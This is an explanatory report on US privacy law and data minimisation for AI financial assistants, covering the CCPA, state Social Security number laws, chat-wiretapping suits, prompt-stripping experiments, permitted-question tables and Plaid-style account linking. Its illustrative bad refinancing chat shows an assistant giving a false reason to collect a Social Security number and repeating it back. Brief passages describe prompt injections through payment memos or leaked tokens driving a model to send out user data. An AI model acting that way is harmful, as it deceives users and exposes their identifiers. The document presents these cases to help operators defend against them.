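The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. It covers ordinary conversations with a general assistant and a bank's records of people who never sought a financial product. It does not cover a logged-in customer's questions about a mortgage, because those fall under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A separate California law requires financial institutions to get consent, not just offer an opt-out, before sharing customer information with most unaffiliated companies.

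The CCPA covers inferences about a user as well as facts the user types. If an assistant infers for a profile that a user is probably Muslim or probably ill, that inference is personal information even when no message mentions religion or health.

#### Collecting and keeping data

Under the CCPA, a company's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal data must be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose it collected the data for, or to another compatible purpose it has disclosed (quoted by Greenberg Traurig). The limit on retention applies even if the assistant never asked for an identifier, because a company that merely receives one has "collected" it and needs a reason to keep it.

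*California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, explains how to apply the test. A company must consider the minimum data needed for its purpose, the possible harm to the person and any safeguards. The purpose must also fit what an ordinary consumer would expect, so a company can't justify collecting Social Security numbers by describing a broad purpose in its privacy notice. For the refinancing question, the balance, rate and closing costs clearly pass the test, while the Social Security number clearly fails.

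When it collects personal data, the company must also say how long it will keep each category, or how it decides. It may struggle to justify keeping an identifier for as long as the account is open if the assistant used it only once or not at all.

#### The right to sue after a breach

Californians can't sue over most violations of the CCPA, which the regulator and the attorney general enforce. They can sue if someone steals certain unencrypted and unredacted data because a company failed to take reasonable security measures. The data must include a name with an identifier such as a Social Security number, or an email address with a password that opens the account.

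The exemption for financial data doesn't apply to suits over data breaches. *California Delete Act Exemptions* (Zwicky, 2026) reproduces the clause, which ends by excluding the section on breach suits. Both the bank and the AI company in the example could therefore face a claim. Each affected Californian can seek $107 to $799 per incident without proving any loss, or the actual loss if it is greater. The theft of transcripts containing the names and Social Security numbers of 10,000 Californians would expose the company to claims of about $1.1 million to $8 million. If the operator had redacted the numbers before storing the transcripts, that would mostly eliminate this claim.

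#### Risk assessments

According to Jackson Lewis, new regulations on risk assessments, security audits and automated decisions generally took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must assess the risks in writing before it begins certain activities, including processing sensitive personal information. For activities that began before 2026 and continue, the assessment is due by 31 December 2027. The first reports to the regulator are due by 1 April 2028.

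Sensitive personal information includes Social Security numbers, so an assistant that regularly receives them probably needs an assessment even if its operator never wanted them. The assessment must identify the minimum personal data that the activity requires, so the operator has to write down whether the assistant needs a Social Security number at all. But the exemption for federally covered data applies here, so a bank can leave out its customers' mortgage chats.

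### Laws on Social Security numbers

Many states have laws specifically about Social Security numbers, most of them written to stop companies from printing the numbers on cards and letters. California's law is typical and does not exempt banks. It bars companies from requiring people to send their number over the internet unless the connection is secure or the number is encrypted. It also bars websites from using the number as a log-in unless users must enter a password or similar proof too.

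An assistant on an ordinary encrypted website automatically satisfies the transmission rule, but one that works by email may not. The log-in rule is more useful because it prevents a chatbot from accepting a Social Security number alone as proof of a user's identity.

New York law goes further and generally bars companies from requiring people to disclose their Social Security number or refusing them a service for withholding it. The law also covers numbers derived from the full one, which arguably includes the last four digits that bank chatbots often ask for. Its broad exceptions include consent, legal requirements, fraud checks and applications for credit, so a lender can still ask for the number on a loan application. A budgeting chatbot that won't continue without the number probably can't rely on any of these exceptions. If it only invites the user to provide the number, the user's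 consent may make the request lawful.

Maine, New Mexico and Rhode Island have narrow laws that stop sellers from requiring a Social Security number for ordinary purchases. These laws come closer than most privacy laws to banning requests for identifiers, but legislators wrote them with forms and shop counters in mind, and they seem to have had little effect on chatbots so far.

### New York's cybersecurity regulation

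New York's Department of Financial Services enforces a security regulation, 23 NYCRR 500. It applies to companies that operate under a New York banking, insurance or financial services license, including state-chartered banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and money transmitters. It does not cover national banks, which get their charters from a federal agency. It also does not cover AI companies without a New York license, though a licensed firm can impose the requirements on them by contract.

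Several of its requirements affect transcripts:

- The firm must regularly and securely dispose of nonpublic information that it no longer needs for business, unless a law requires it to keep the data.
- It must encrypt that information when it travels over outside networks and when it is in storage. Only for storage may the firm use another control, if encryption isn't feasible.
- It must assess its vendors' security, which includes that of a chatbot supplier or model provider.
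- It must report many security incidents to the Department within 72 hours.

The regulation defines nonpublic information more narrowly than the federal Act. For individuals, the term mainly covers health information, or a name combined with data such as a Social Security number, account number or password. The homeowner's balance and interest rate may not count, but adding the Social Security number brings the transcript under the disposal and encryption rules.

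The Department amended the regulation in 2023 and phased in the changes over two years. The last change, on 1 November 2025, required multi-factor authentication for all access and a formal inventory of information systems, according to *Financial Services Regulatory Deadline Tracker 2023-2026* (2026), a checklist from the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts. The Department's October 2024 guidance on AI added no new duties, but it reminded firms that the disposal rule covers data they use for AI and suggested watching for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract customer information.

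The state's consumer protection office has put the burden of protecting personal data on users. In a November 2026 alert, it advised New Yorkers to keep even their names and addresses out of chatbots, according to *New York warns against sharing private information with AI chatbots*. Following that advice would make it difficult for customers to use their own bank's chatbot.

### Breach notices

Every state requires companies to tell people when someone steals certain data about them. These laws typically cover a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or an account number and the code needed to use it. Encrypted data usually doesn't count if the key is safe. Since December 2024, New York has required notice within 30 days, and California has had the same deadline since January 2026. Some states let a financial institution follow its federal regulator's notice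 rules instead.

In most states, a company wouldn't have to notify anyone if a thief took a transcript containing a homeowner's name, loan balance and interest rate, even though these details reveal a good deal. It would have to send a notice if the transcript also contained the homeowner's Social Security number. A company that can't tell which transcripts contain such identifiers will have to search them all before the notification deadline or notify everyone.

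If a breach happens at a vendor, the vendor normally has to tell the company that owns the data, which then tells the people affected. Montana requires the vendor to tell the company immediately after discovering the breach, according to Constangy. A bank whose chatbot supplier rents a model from a third company needs contracts requiring that a breach at either company be reported to the bank.

### Wiretapping claims over chat tools

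Since about 2022, plaintiffs have used wiretapping laws against companies whose website chat runs on an outside vendor's system. They argue that the vendor is listening in on the customer's conversation with the company, and that the company is helping it do so. Most of these cases rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967, which requires everyone in a conversation to consent and allows $5,000 per violation without proof of loss. Federal wiretapping law is much less useful to plaintiffs because it usually requires only one party's consent, and the company that installed the chat tool has given it. The California statute has no general exemption for financial institutions, so a bank can't avoid such a claim by citing the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act.

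Courts disagree about when a vendor counts as an outsider. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a federal court in California dismissed claims over software that recorded website visits, reasoning that a vendor that stores data only for its client is a tool, like a tape recorder. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge of the same court asked whether the vendor was capable of using the data for its own purposes. This test is harder for vendors to pass, since the plaintiff doesn't have to show that the vendor actually used the data that way.

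In two 2025 rulings, courts applying the capability test let claims against AI vendors proceed, without deciding whether the vendors were liable. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies such as Verizon sued over a Google system that transcribed calls and suggested replies. The court refused to dismiss the case because Google could allegedly use the calls to improve its models, although its terms required the client's permission first. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer gave a name, address and card details to an AI system that took orders for a pizza chain, and the court also let the claim proceed.

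In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), the most relevant chat case, a visitor sued the shoe company over its chat box, which ran on Salesforce software. The federal appeals court for California ruled for Converse because there was no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages, or tried to, while they were in transit. One judge would also have held that the part of the statute about telephone wires doesn't apply to the internet. The decision isn't binding precedent.

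A company that rents a language model may find it harder to use Converse's defense. Salesforce could say that it only carried and stored the messages, but a model has to process each message to write a reply. The provider can still argue that the message had already arrived when the model processed it and was no longer in transit. Its case would be stronger if it also had no right or technical ability to reuse the text, which is what matters under the capability test.

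Other states may differ. The highest court in Massachusetts held in *Vita v. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024) that the state's wiretapping law does not clearly cover tracking of web browsing, but it distinguished browsing from messages between people. A chat with a human bank employee looks more like a message between people, and a chat with a bot falls somewhere between the two.

The safest defense is consent. In an earlier stage of the *Javier* case, the appeals court said that consent must come before the recording starts. An operator should therefore disclose the vendor's role before the user types anything, not in a link at the end of the chat. Trackers on a chat page seem harder to defend than the chat vendor, because an advertising company that receives a prompt word for word can usually use it for its own purposes, and few users will have agreed to that.

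### Whether federal law displaces these rules

No federal statute or order appears to have displaced these state rules as of December 2026. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it, but a state law that gives people more protection does not count as inconsistent. Under the Act, the CFPB decides whether a state law is more protective. In 2024 the CFPB thought general state privacy laws would usually meet that test. Its current leadership may disagree, as it already does on credit reporting, where the CFPB said in October 2025 that federal law broadly overrides state law.

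National banks can separately argue that a state privacy rule doesn't apply to them, because federal banking law overrides state consumer financial laws that significantly interfere with their powers. The Bureau considered it unlikely that privacy laws would interfere that much. The argument rarely comes up under general privacy laws that exempt banks, but a national bank could try it against a state's rules on Social Security numbers.

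President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and it targeted AI laws, whereas most of the rules above aren't specific to AI. California's regulations on automated decisions are probably more vulnerable to a challenge than its limits on collecting data.

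Congress could displace much more state law. EPIC says that the SECURE Data Act, the companion to the GUARD bill, would override Delaware's privacy law, for example. But a privacy expert quoted in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) called the chance of a comprehensive law passing this year "vanishingly small". In *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), the law firm Wiley tells companies to prepare for 1 January, when Delaware's amendments and the new laws in Louisiana and Oklahoma take effect.

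## Deciding what the assistant may ask for

Federal fair-lending rules generally bar lenders from asking credit applicants about topics such as race, religion or plans to have children, but neither those rules nor the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act stops an assistant from asking for a Social Security number or a password. Most state limits exempt the data banks hold, so an operator has to write its own list of permitted questions. Such a list is based on data minimisation, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines as collecting, using and sharing only necessary personal information. Because what is necessary depends on the task, the operator has to list the permitted questions for each task separately.

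### Writing the list

1. List the tasks the assistant performs, working from real conversations if there are any.
2. For each task, write down the facts that change the answer. If the answer stays the same without a fact, drop it.
3. Try a coarser version of each remaining fact, such as a range, a rounded amount or the last four digits. Keep the coarse version if the user could still act on the answer.
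4. Put every item in one of three classes: "may ask", "ask only through a separate form" that the model never reads, or "never ask". Treat anything missing from the list as "never ask" until someone adds it.

*What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026), a paper on assistants' memory, instructs a model to follow a similar procedure. The model must state the user's task, list only the information critical to it and remove "nice-to-have extras". The last step takes some discipline in finance because almost any fact about a person would be useful.

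The result for eight common tasks might look like this.

| Task | May ask | Separate form only | Never ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly budget | Take-home pay and spending by category, to the nearest $50 | Account linking, if the user wants it | Account numbers, bank password |
| Paying down debt | Each debt's rounded balance, exact rate and minimum payment | Account linking | Card numbers, Social Security number |
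| Disputing a charge | Merchant, date, amount, what went wrong; last four digits if the user has several cards | Receipts and the signed-in dispute form | Full card number, security code, PIN |
| Loan or refinancing estimate | Rounded loan amount, exact rate, years, closing costs, credit score range | The lender's application, with Social Security number, birth date and proof of income | Bank password, one-time code |
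| Tax estimate | Filing status, household, expected income, tax already paid | Pay stub or tax form | Social Security number, tax-filing PIN |
| Lost card | Last four digits, whether any recent charges look wrong | Signed-in controls to freeze and replace the card | Full card number, PIN, one-time code |
| Retirement savings | Age, rounded savings, contribution rate, employer match | Account linking | Exact birth date, brokerage password |
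| Explaining a credit score | Score range, the factor the user wants explained | The credit bureau's identity check | Social Security number, security answers |

The tax row follows OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the help page for its finance service. The service's tax checkup asks for the four items in that row, and users can type the amounts without linking a bank account or uploading anything. For credit scores, OpenAI tells users to enter personal information and verification codes in a form run by the credit bureau Experian, not in the conversation. The other rows are a starting point that an operator should adjust to its own products.

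Only some numbers can be rounded safely. Suppose the homeowner owes $300,000 at 7% with 25 years left, and can refinance over the same period at 6% for $6,000 in closing costs. The monthly payment falls by about $187, so the savings cover the closing costs in 32 months. If the exact balance is $303,412, it still takes about 32 months. But if the new rate is 6.4% and someone rounds it to 6%, it actually takes 53 months, and a homeowner who plans to move in four years would wrongly decide to refinance. The assistant should therefore accept a rounded balance but ask for the exact rate.

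The last four digits of a card number reveal little and are useful for identifying one card among those the bank has on file. The last four digits of a Social Security number are more sensitive. Until 2011, the first three digits depended on where the person applied, which makes them easier to guess, so the last four are much of what an attacker would still need to find out.

A bank's own assistant can ask for less than the table allows, because it can look up a signed-in customer's cards and balances. The bank still has to decide how much of that data to give the model. *AskWearables* (2026), a paper on AI agents that read data from fitness devices, uses the term "context over-exposure" for giving a model more personal data than the question needs. If a user asks whether the grocery budget will last the month, ordinary software can add up the one total needed from the bank feed, so the model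 doesn't have to receive the user's payments to the pharmacy and the mosque.

Some questions don't match any row in the table. It can be hard to tell what data a request in everyday language requires, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* lists among the difficulties of data minimisation for AI agents. For example, "Can we afford a baby?" could be about a budget, health insurance or months of unpaid leave. The assistant should ask which of these the user means before asking about money.

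### Contextual integrity

The table lists a Social Security number under "separate form" for a loan application and under "never ask" for a tax estimate. Contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, explains why the same number can belong in both categories. Under this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes each flow by five things: the type of data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the conditions of the transfer.

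When a homeowner gives a lender their Social Security number for a credit check, they share it in a way people expect of a loan application. If the homeowner types the same number into a chatbot to compare two interest rates, the recipient and the conditions change, and no norm supports sharing it. On this theory, a number can be private without being secret from everyone, so a single list of "sensitive data" will always be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

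Tran and colleagues based their survey of ChatGPT users on this theory. Each person rated 30 short scenarios in which an outside organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven features: the recipient, its location, its purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether someone had removed identifying details.

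On a 100-point scale, respondents rated the scenarios 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern on average. Compared with asking for consent in advance, collecting the data without telling users lowered the appropriateness rating by 4.2 points. Keeping identifying details lowered it by 2.0 points, and not anonymizing the conversations lowered it by 1.4. The recipient, location, purpose and kind of conversation had no detectable effect.

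That result fits the theory poorly, since the theory predicts that people would mind sharing with a hospital less than with an advertiser, or at least differently. Perhaps the respondents disliked every version so much that the recipient hardly mattered. The effects that did appear are small, so removing identifiers makes sharing slightly more acceptable but doesn't make people comfortable with it. The scenarios didn't include financial conversations, and they concerned what happens to a chat afterwards, whereas an operator writing a list of questions needs to know what people will accept being asked.

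The survey also asked respondents how willing they were to give chatbots access to various data in return for more personalised answers. Average willingness was 62.9 out of 100 for chat history, 34.9 for search history, 21.4 for the contents of a device and 16.6 for email. An assistant that needs one figure from a pay stub should therefore let the user type it before suggesting that they connect their inbox. This also reduces a security risk. OpenAI aims to remove Social Security numbers from documents uploaded during a tax checkup, but warns that the model may still receive them in information it retrieves through Gmail.

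### How far prompts can be stripped

Several recent experiments have measured how much personal data a model can do without. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) tested 533 prompts containing personal details such as names, places, dates and employers. About 60% came from real chatbot conversations, and the rest were medical and legal exam questions. Each detail could be deleted, replaced with something vaguer ("a city in the U.S." for New York), or kept, so a prompt with five details had 3⁵, or 243, possible versions. A search program started from the most heavily stripped version and restored details step by step until the answer was good enough. For the conversations, this meant that another model judged the new answer to be as good as the original, and for the exam questions, that the model answered correctly five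 times out of five.

On the real conversations, GPT-5 kept its answer quality with 85.7% of the details deleted and another 8.6% made vaguer, so only 5.7% had to stay as written. The share that could be deleted was 74.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 19.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the nine models. More capable models generally needed fewer details, and today's leading models are stronger than any in the experiment, so at least as much can probably be deleted without making their answers worse.

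The same models were poor at judging which details they needed. When the researchers asked them to choose in one pass which details to delete, they mostly kept more than necessary, and often made a detail vaguer when they could have deleted it without harm. This is a good reason to write the list in advance instead of telling the model to ask for "only what you need".

Making a detail vaguer also reveals more than deleting it. Two other models tried to guess the original details and, depending on the dataset, recovered 2.7% to 7.7% of those that had been deleted and 5.6% to 14.9% of those that had been made vaguer. If a task doesn't need the user's age, the assistant shouldn't ask for an age range either.

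None of the four datasets specialised in finance, where the personal details are often the numbers needed for the calculation. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, looked at financial information separately. They took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each, removed the statements one at a time, and had a second model score the answers. When the user only wanted information, removing financial details slightly improved the answers, by 0.56 on the scoring model's scale. When the user wanted a problem solved, the answers depended heavily on those details. For example, a user doesn't need to state their salary to learn how an adjustable-rate mortgage works, but does to find out whether they can afford one.

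Liu and colleagues also found that for such problems a made-up figure worked better than a blank, because the model could still demonstrate the calculation. But their scoring model rewarded answers that looked good, and a homeowner needs one that is right for their own loan, so a rounded true figure seems better than either a made-up one or a blank.

### Putting the list into effect

The easiest method is a system instruction, text from the operator that the software places in the context window ahead of the conversation. An example in *When and What to Ask* (2026), a paper on training models to ask clarifying questions, tells the model to question the user as an expert would but "not request phone numbers, ID numbers, or other sensitive data". That wording is too vague for finance, since a model could reasonably decide that income is sensitive and stop asking for it. An operator should name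 the items instead:

> Ask only for the items listed for the current task. Never ask for a Social Security number, full card or account number, password, PIN or one-time code. If the user gives you one, do not repeat it.

*Loose Lips* (2026), which studies leaks in conversations between AI agents, includes an instruction based on contextual integrity that tells the model to pass on information only if the person who shared it could reasonably expect that use. This instruction can cover situations that nobody thought to list, but it relies on the model's judgment, which Zhou and colleagues found to be the weak point. It probably works best as a fallback for requests that the table doesn't cover.

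A model can ignore any instruction, and a prompt injection may override it. Fixed dialogue steps are more reliable. Ordinary software chooses the next question, and the model only words it and interprets the reply, so the operator can write or check every question beforehand. This works well for a lost card or a disputed charge, where the steps rarely vary, but poorly for an open-ended conversation about a family's budget. As a compromise, the model can choose its questions from an approved list while the software rejects any others. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* imposes a similar constraint on the data its model selects.

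Model developers also train for privacy. Anthropic says it trains its models to respect privacy through a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. It also credits later stages of training with reducing the personal data in Claude's outputs. An operator that rents a model benefits from this training but can't adjust it to fit a table like the one above.

An operator that trains its own model should be careful about what it rewards. In *When and What to Ask*, an evaluator checks whether the user provided or confirmed every item on a checklist before the model gave its final answer. A lender that used its loan application as the checklist would train the model to press for a Social Security number.

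#### What developers' published rules require

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that, whatever an operator instructs, Claude should by default never facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorized data collection or privacy violations". But a lender could tell Claude to demand a Social Security number before discussing interest rates, and in many states that might not be clearly illegal. Operators therefore still need their own list of what Claude may ask for. The document makes such a list easy to enforce because it tells Claude to be less wary of instructions that make it more cautious than of instructions that loosen its defaults.

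OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In one example from the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The assistant should comply, and refusing counts as a violation. By the same logic, an assistant shouldn't refuse to sort the transactions in a bank statement just because an account number is printed at the top. It can sort them and leave the number out of its reply.

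If an agent fills in web pages, a rule against asking for personal data must also forbid entering it unless the task requires it, because the agent can disclose data without asking the user anything. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tests agents for three faults: requesting data the task doesn't need, re-entering a phone number in an unnecessary box labelled something like "Priority Scheduling", and filling in optional fields such as a date of birth.

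### One refinancing conversation, done badly and done well

In the bad version, the homeowner writes, "Should I refinance? I owe about $300,000 at 7% with 25 years left." The assistant replies, "Happy to help! To pull up your options, please give me your full name, date of birth and Social Security number." The homeowner types all three. The assistant repeats the Social Security number back "to confirm" and asks for the homeowner's employer and annual income, which the homeowner also provides. The assistant finally asks about the new rate and the closing costs, which it needed from the start.

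This assistant can't look up any options, so its reason for asking was false. It also repeated the number, which put a second copy in the transcript. The employer and income would matter to a lender deciding whether to approve the loan, but they don't affect the comparison the homeowner asked for.

In the good version, the homeowner sees a line above the message box before typing: "You won't need your Social Security number, account numbers or passwords here." *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a study of people seeking health information, recommends this kind of upfront guidance, with concrete examples of what not to enter. It also notes that people may still share such information by accident, as this homeowner does in a first message that gives the balance, rate and remaining years, and then a Social Security number "in case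 you need it".

The assistant replies, "I don't need your Social Security number for this. To remove it, you can delete this conversation when we're done and check your saved memories too. To compare the loans, I need the new interest rate, as precisely as you have it, and a rough figure for closing costs."

The homeowner answers: "6%, and about $6,000."

"Over the same 25 years, your payment would drop by about $187 a month," the assistant says, "so you'd recover the closing costs in about 32 months. If you expect to sell before then, refinancing would probably lose you money. Do you plan to stay longer than that?"

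The homeowner plans to stay for ten years and asks what rate a lender would offer. The assistant says that a rough credit score range is enough for a general idea. It adds that an actual offer requires an application, and that the Social Security number goes in the lender's own form.

The assistant deals with the number in two sentences, without lecturing, and asks only for what it needs for the next step. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports a trial in which some chatbots had instructions to extract personal data. Participants who felt uncomfortable with the questions generally preferred the chatbot to deal fully with their concern before asking any follow-ups. In the good version, the assistant asks for the new rate because it can't answer without it, but it doesn't ask for the credit score until the homeowner raises a question that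 depends on it.

The assistant's advice on deletion has to match the product. In ChatGPT, deleting a conversation, a financial memory and a saved tax document are separate steps. An assistant must not say it has erased a number unless the software has done so, and if a bank has to keep its transcripts, its assistant should say so. If the user typed a password, the assistant should tell them to change it, because deleting the chat won't undo the exposure.

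The operator also has to apply the rule to text outside the assistant's replies, such as the conversation's automatic title or a saved memory. If either contains the number, careful wording in the replies does little to protect it. A filter that removes the number before the model reads it would avoid the problem, but filters miss some identifiers.

### Worse advice and weaker fraud checks

One objection is that an assistant that asks for less gives worse advice. The objection is weak for identifiers and credentials, since no budget or loan comparison uses a Social Security number in its calculations. It is stronger for facts such as income, debts and dependents. An operator that banned questions about those facts to protect privacy would get the generic answers that Liu and colleagues' results predict. Anthropic's constitution also counts poor answers to financial questions "out of excessive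 caution" as a failure.

The "may ask" column exists to prevent this, and the assistant should use it freely. It can also let the user skip a question and explain how that affects the answer. For example, without the closing costs, it can give the monthly saving but not the break-even date. The table will still lack some useful facts at first. An easy way to find them is to review conversations in which users had to correct the assistant's assumptions.

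Banks ask for personal details to stop fraud, but a signed-in session is better evidence of identity than a correct Social Security number. The number proves only that someone has it, and thieves have had many chances to steal or buy these numbers. A bank can also check the device and the pattern of transactions without asking the customer anything.

The policy makes it harder to help customers who can't sign in. Someone who has lost both a phone and a wallet may be unable to use the card controls, and an assistant that may not ask for identifiers has to send that person to a staffed phone line, which is slower at a bad moment. Banks also have to collect an identification number from most people who open an account. So the operator still needs a safe place for users to enter identifiers and prove who they are, outside the text the model reads.

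## Linking accounts and checking identity outside the chat

An assistant that never asks for identifiers may still need a user's real balances, or proof of who the user is. The usual solution is to send the user to a page run by a bank or another company, where they sign in or prove their identity. The assistant's software then gets back an access token or confirmation that the user was verified.

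### How an account link works

Most account links use OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard that lets one service read data held by another without learning the password. Suppose the homeowner wants an assistant to see a checking account, to judge whether a new mortgage payment would fit the budget. If the link runs through an aggregator such as Plaid, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The operator's server tells the aggregator what kinds of data it wants. The aggregator replies with a short-lived token that opens its sign-in window.
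2. The homeowner picks a bank in that window, so the aggregator learns where the account is.
3. The aggregator sends the homeowner's browser to the bank's own site or app, with a request that names the aggregator and the data.
4. The homeowner signs in at the bank with a password and usually a one-time code. Only the bank receives them.
5. The bank asks the homeowner to approve a scope, meaning the accounts and kinds of data it will share.
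6. The bank sends the browser back to the aggregator with a single-use code. A thief who intercepted the code normally couldn't use it, because the aggregator must also prove its own identity to the bank.
7. The aggregator's server exchanges the code for an access token, directly with the bank.
8. The aggregator passes a temporary token to the operator's app, and the operator's server exchanges it for an access token of its own, which works only at the aggregator.
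9. When the homeowner asks a question, the operator's software fetches the data with its token and puts what the model needs into the context window.

| Party | Learns | Doesn't learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | Password, one-time code, who is requesting the data | The conversation with the assistant |
| Aggregator | The name of the bank, the approved account data | Password, one-time code, the conversation |
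| Operator | The account data it fetches, the conversation | Password, one-time code |
| Model | Whatever the software puts in the context window | Password, one-time code, access tokens |

The last row depends on careful engineering. If an error message containing an access token ends up in the context window, a prompt injection could make the model reveal the token.

The aggregator row isn't always true either. If a bank doesn't support OAuth, the user types the bank password into the aggregator's window, and the aggregator signs in as the user. Some ChatGPT account links seem to work this way. OpenAI tells users whose sign-in fails to check their spelling, because Plaid may treat usernames and passwords as case-sensitive even if the bank doesn't. That advice makes sense only if some users type their bank password into Plaid's window.

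### Handing over a password instead

A customer can also give an assistant their bank password. The assistant can then do nearly everything the customer can do online, which typically includes sending money, changing the mailing address and downloading statements with full account numbers. The customer can't limit that access to one account or to viewing, and can end it only by changing the password. The bank also has trouble distinguishing the assistant from the customer or a thief.

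A thief who steals a read-only token can see the linked data until someone revokes the token, but can't send money with it. To see the data, the thief usually needs the operator's own keys as well.

Browser agents are harder to protect because they work on the bank's website, where someone has to sign in. OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, which launched in January 2025, handed the browser back to the user for log-ins, and OpenAI said Operator took no screenshots while the user was in control. This keeps the password from the model, but after the user signs in, the agent can do as much in the account as if it had the password.

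Under Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a customer can already appoint a human delegate, who gets a separate username and password and may be allowed only to view the account. A bank could give an AI agent a similar log-in with a spending limit, and the bank's records would then show which actions the agent took.

### What the 2026 products can see

OpenAI now offers Finances in ChatGPT to free users in the US as well as subscribers. Anthropic started rolling out a similar service on its paid US plans in November, according to its *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026). Sierra, which supplies AI customer service agents to other companies, lets those agents request a Plaid link during a conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026).

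| | ChatGPT Finances | Claude Personal Finance | Sierra's agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account link | Plaid | Plaid | Plaid, opened during the chat |
| Account data | Balances, transactions, investments and debts, but not full account numbers | Bank name; account names, types and last four digits; balances and credit limits; up to two years of transactions | Cash-flow data, in the lending example |
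| Credit data | Experian report and score, updated monthly | None listed | None listed |
| Use of the data | Answers questions; can't move money | Answers questions; can't move money | Continues a task, such as a loan application |

Anthropic says Claude neither asks for nor sees the bank password. The company also says it doesn't train models on conversations in the app's finance section, while OpenAI applies the training setting the user has chosen for ChatGPT as a whole.

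In ChatGPT's credit feature, users verify their identity in Experian's own form, which keeps the check away from the model. OpenAI receives the connection status and the credit data the user has agreed to share. The Experian link is separate from Plaid's, so a user can connect a credit report without connecting a bank.

In Sierra's lending example, a borrower's credit score is too low to qualify. Previously, the borrower had to wait for a loan officer to check income and spending by hand. Now the agent asks the borrower to link a bank account, reviews the cash flow and continues the application. The link is useful here, but a borrower in the middle of an application may not feel free to refuse. The lender should offer another way to prove income and, before the sign-in window opens, say what the agent will see. A homeowner who only wants to compare two interest rates doesn't need a link,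 because typing in four numbers is enough and reveals much less than a bank feed.

Unlike these services, ChatGPT's Wallet is for spending money. Bonk (2026), in *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, reported in November that Wallet would let OpenAI's agents make purchases for the user. OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT can't move money therefore applies to Finances, not to ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's help page also mentions outside plugins that support transactions such as trades.

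An agent can pay without the card number reaching the model. Card networks can replace the number with a payment token that works only for a particular agent or merchant, so a stolen token is less useful than a stolen card number. Visa also requires a provider of agent payments to register and to verify that each instruction came from the user, according to the law firm Goodwin's guide *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026).

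### What a read-only link still exposes

Dylan Lerner, an analyst quoted by American Banker, said access to passwords and account numbers is more sensitive than access to balances and transactions. That is true of the risk of theft, but a read-only link can still do harm.

Transactions can also expose people who never agreed to link the account. Wells Fargo's data-sharing terms cover accounts that are "individually or jointly owned", so one spouse may be able to link a joint account that shows the other's payments to a divorce lawyer.

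An impostor could also use the data to pose as the bank when calling a customer, or as the customer when calling the bank. Knowing the last four digits of a card and the last three purchases would make the caller sound convincing.

Linking a bank account also lets anyone who can send the user a small payment try a prompt injection in the memo. The model can't move money through a read-only link, but if it can also browse the web or send email, it might send the user's transaction data to the attacker. An operator can reduce this risk by removing memos from the data and disabling those tools while bank data is in the context window.

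Someone may still be able to take money from an account linked as "read-only". Plaid sells a separate product that gives apps a customer's account and routing numbers, which are enough to attempt a debit. An assistant that only answers questions should never request these numbers. Some banks supply a substitute account number that they can cancel without closing the account.

### Sign-in windows that look like the bank's

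Users of payment apps such as Venmo sued Plaid in 2020 in a federal court in California. They alleged that Plaid had shown them log-in screens designed to look like their own banks', so that they didn't realise they were giving their passwords to another company, and that it used the passwords to collect far more transaction history than the apps needed. In 2021 the judge dismissed some claims but let others proceed, including one under California's law against phishing. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $58 million, delete some data and explain its role more clearly, in a settlement the court approved in 2022. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the screens were deceptive. TD Bank and PNC separately sued Plaid in 2020 for using their names and logos on such screens.

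OAuth solves much of this problem because the user signs in on the bank's real page. But a window inside an app may have no address bar, so the user can't easily check whose page it is. An operator should open the bank's page in the phone's normal browser or in the bank's own app. A password manager then adds another check because it offers the saved password only at the correct web address. OpenAI tells users whose sign-in fails to try again without a password manager. This may fix the error, but it removes one of the few protections that work against a fake page even when the user isn't paying attention.

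The model also shouldn't write sign-in links. If the operator's software always shows the same button for linking an account, users can learn to distrust any link in the text of a reply.

### Scopes wider than the task

A bank may ask for much broader permission than the assistant needs. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* requires customers to prove their identity, accept the terms and choose which accounts to share. But the bank may then share data from those accounts including the customer's address, birth date, income and tax data, plus anything else available through online banking "now and in the future". The receiving company may use the data for its own purposes under its own terms, and Wells Fargo accepts no liability if that company suffers a breach.

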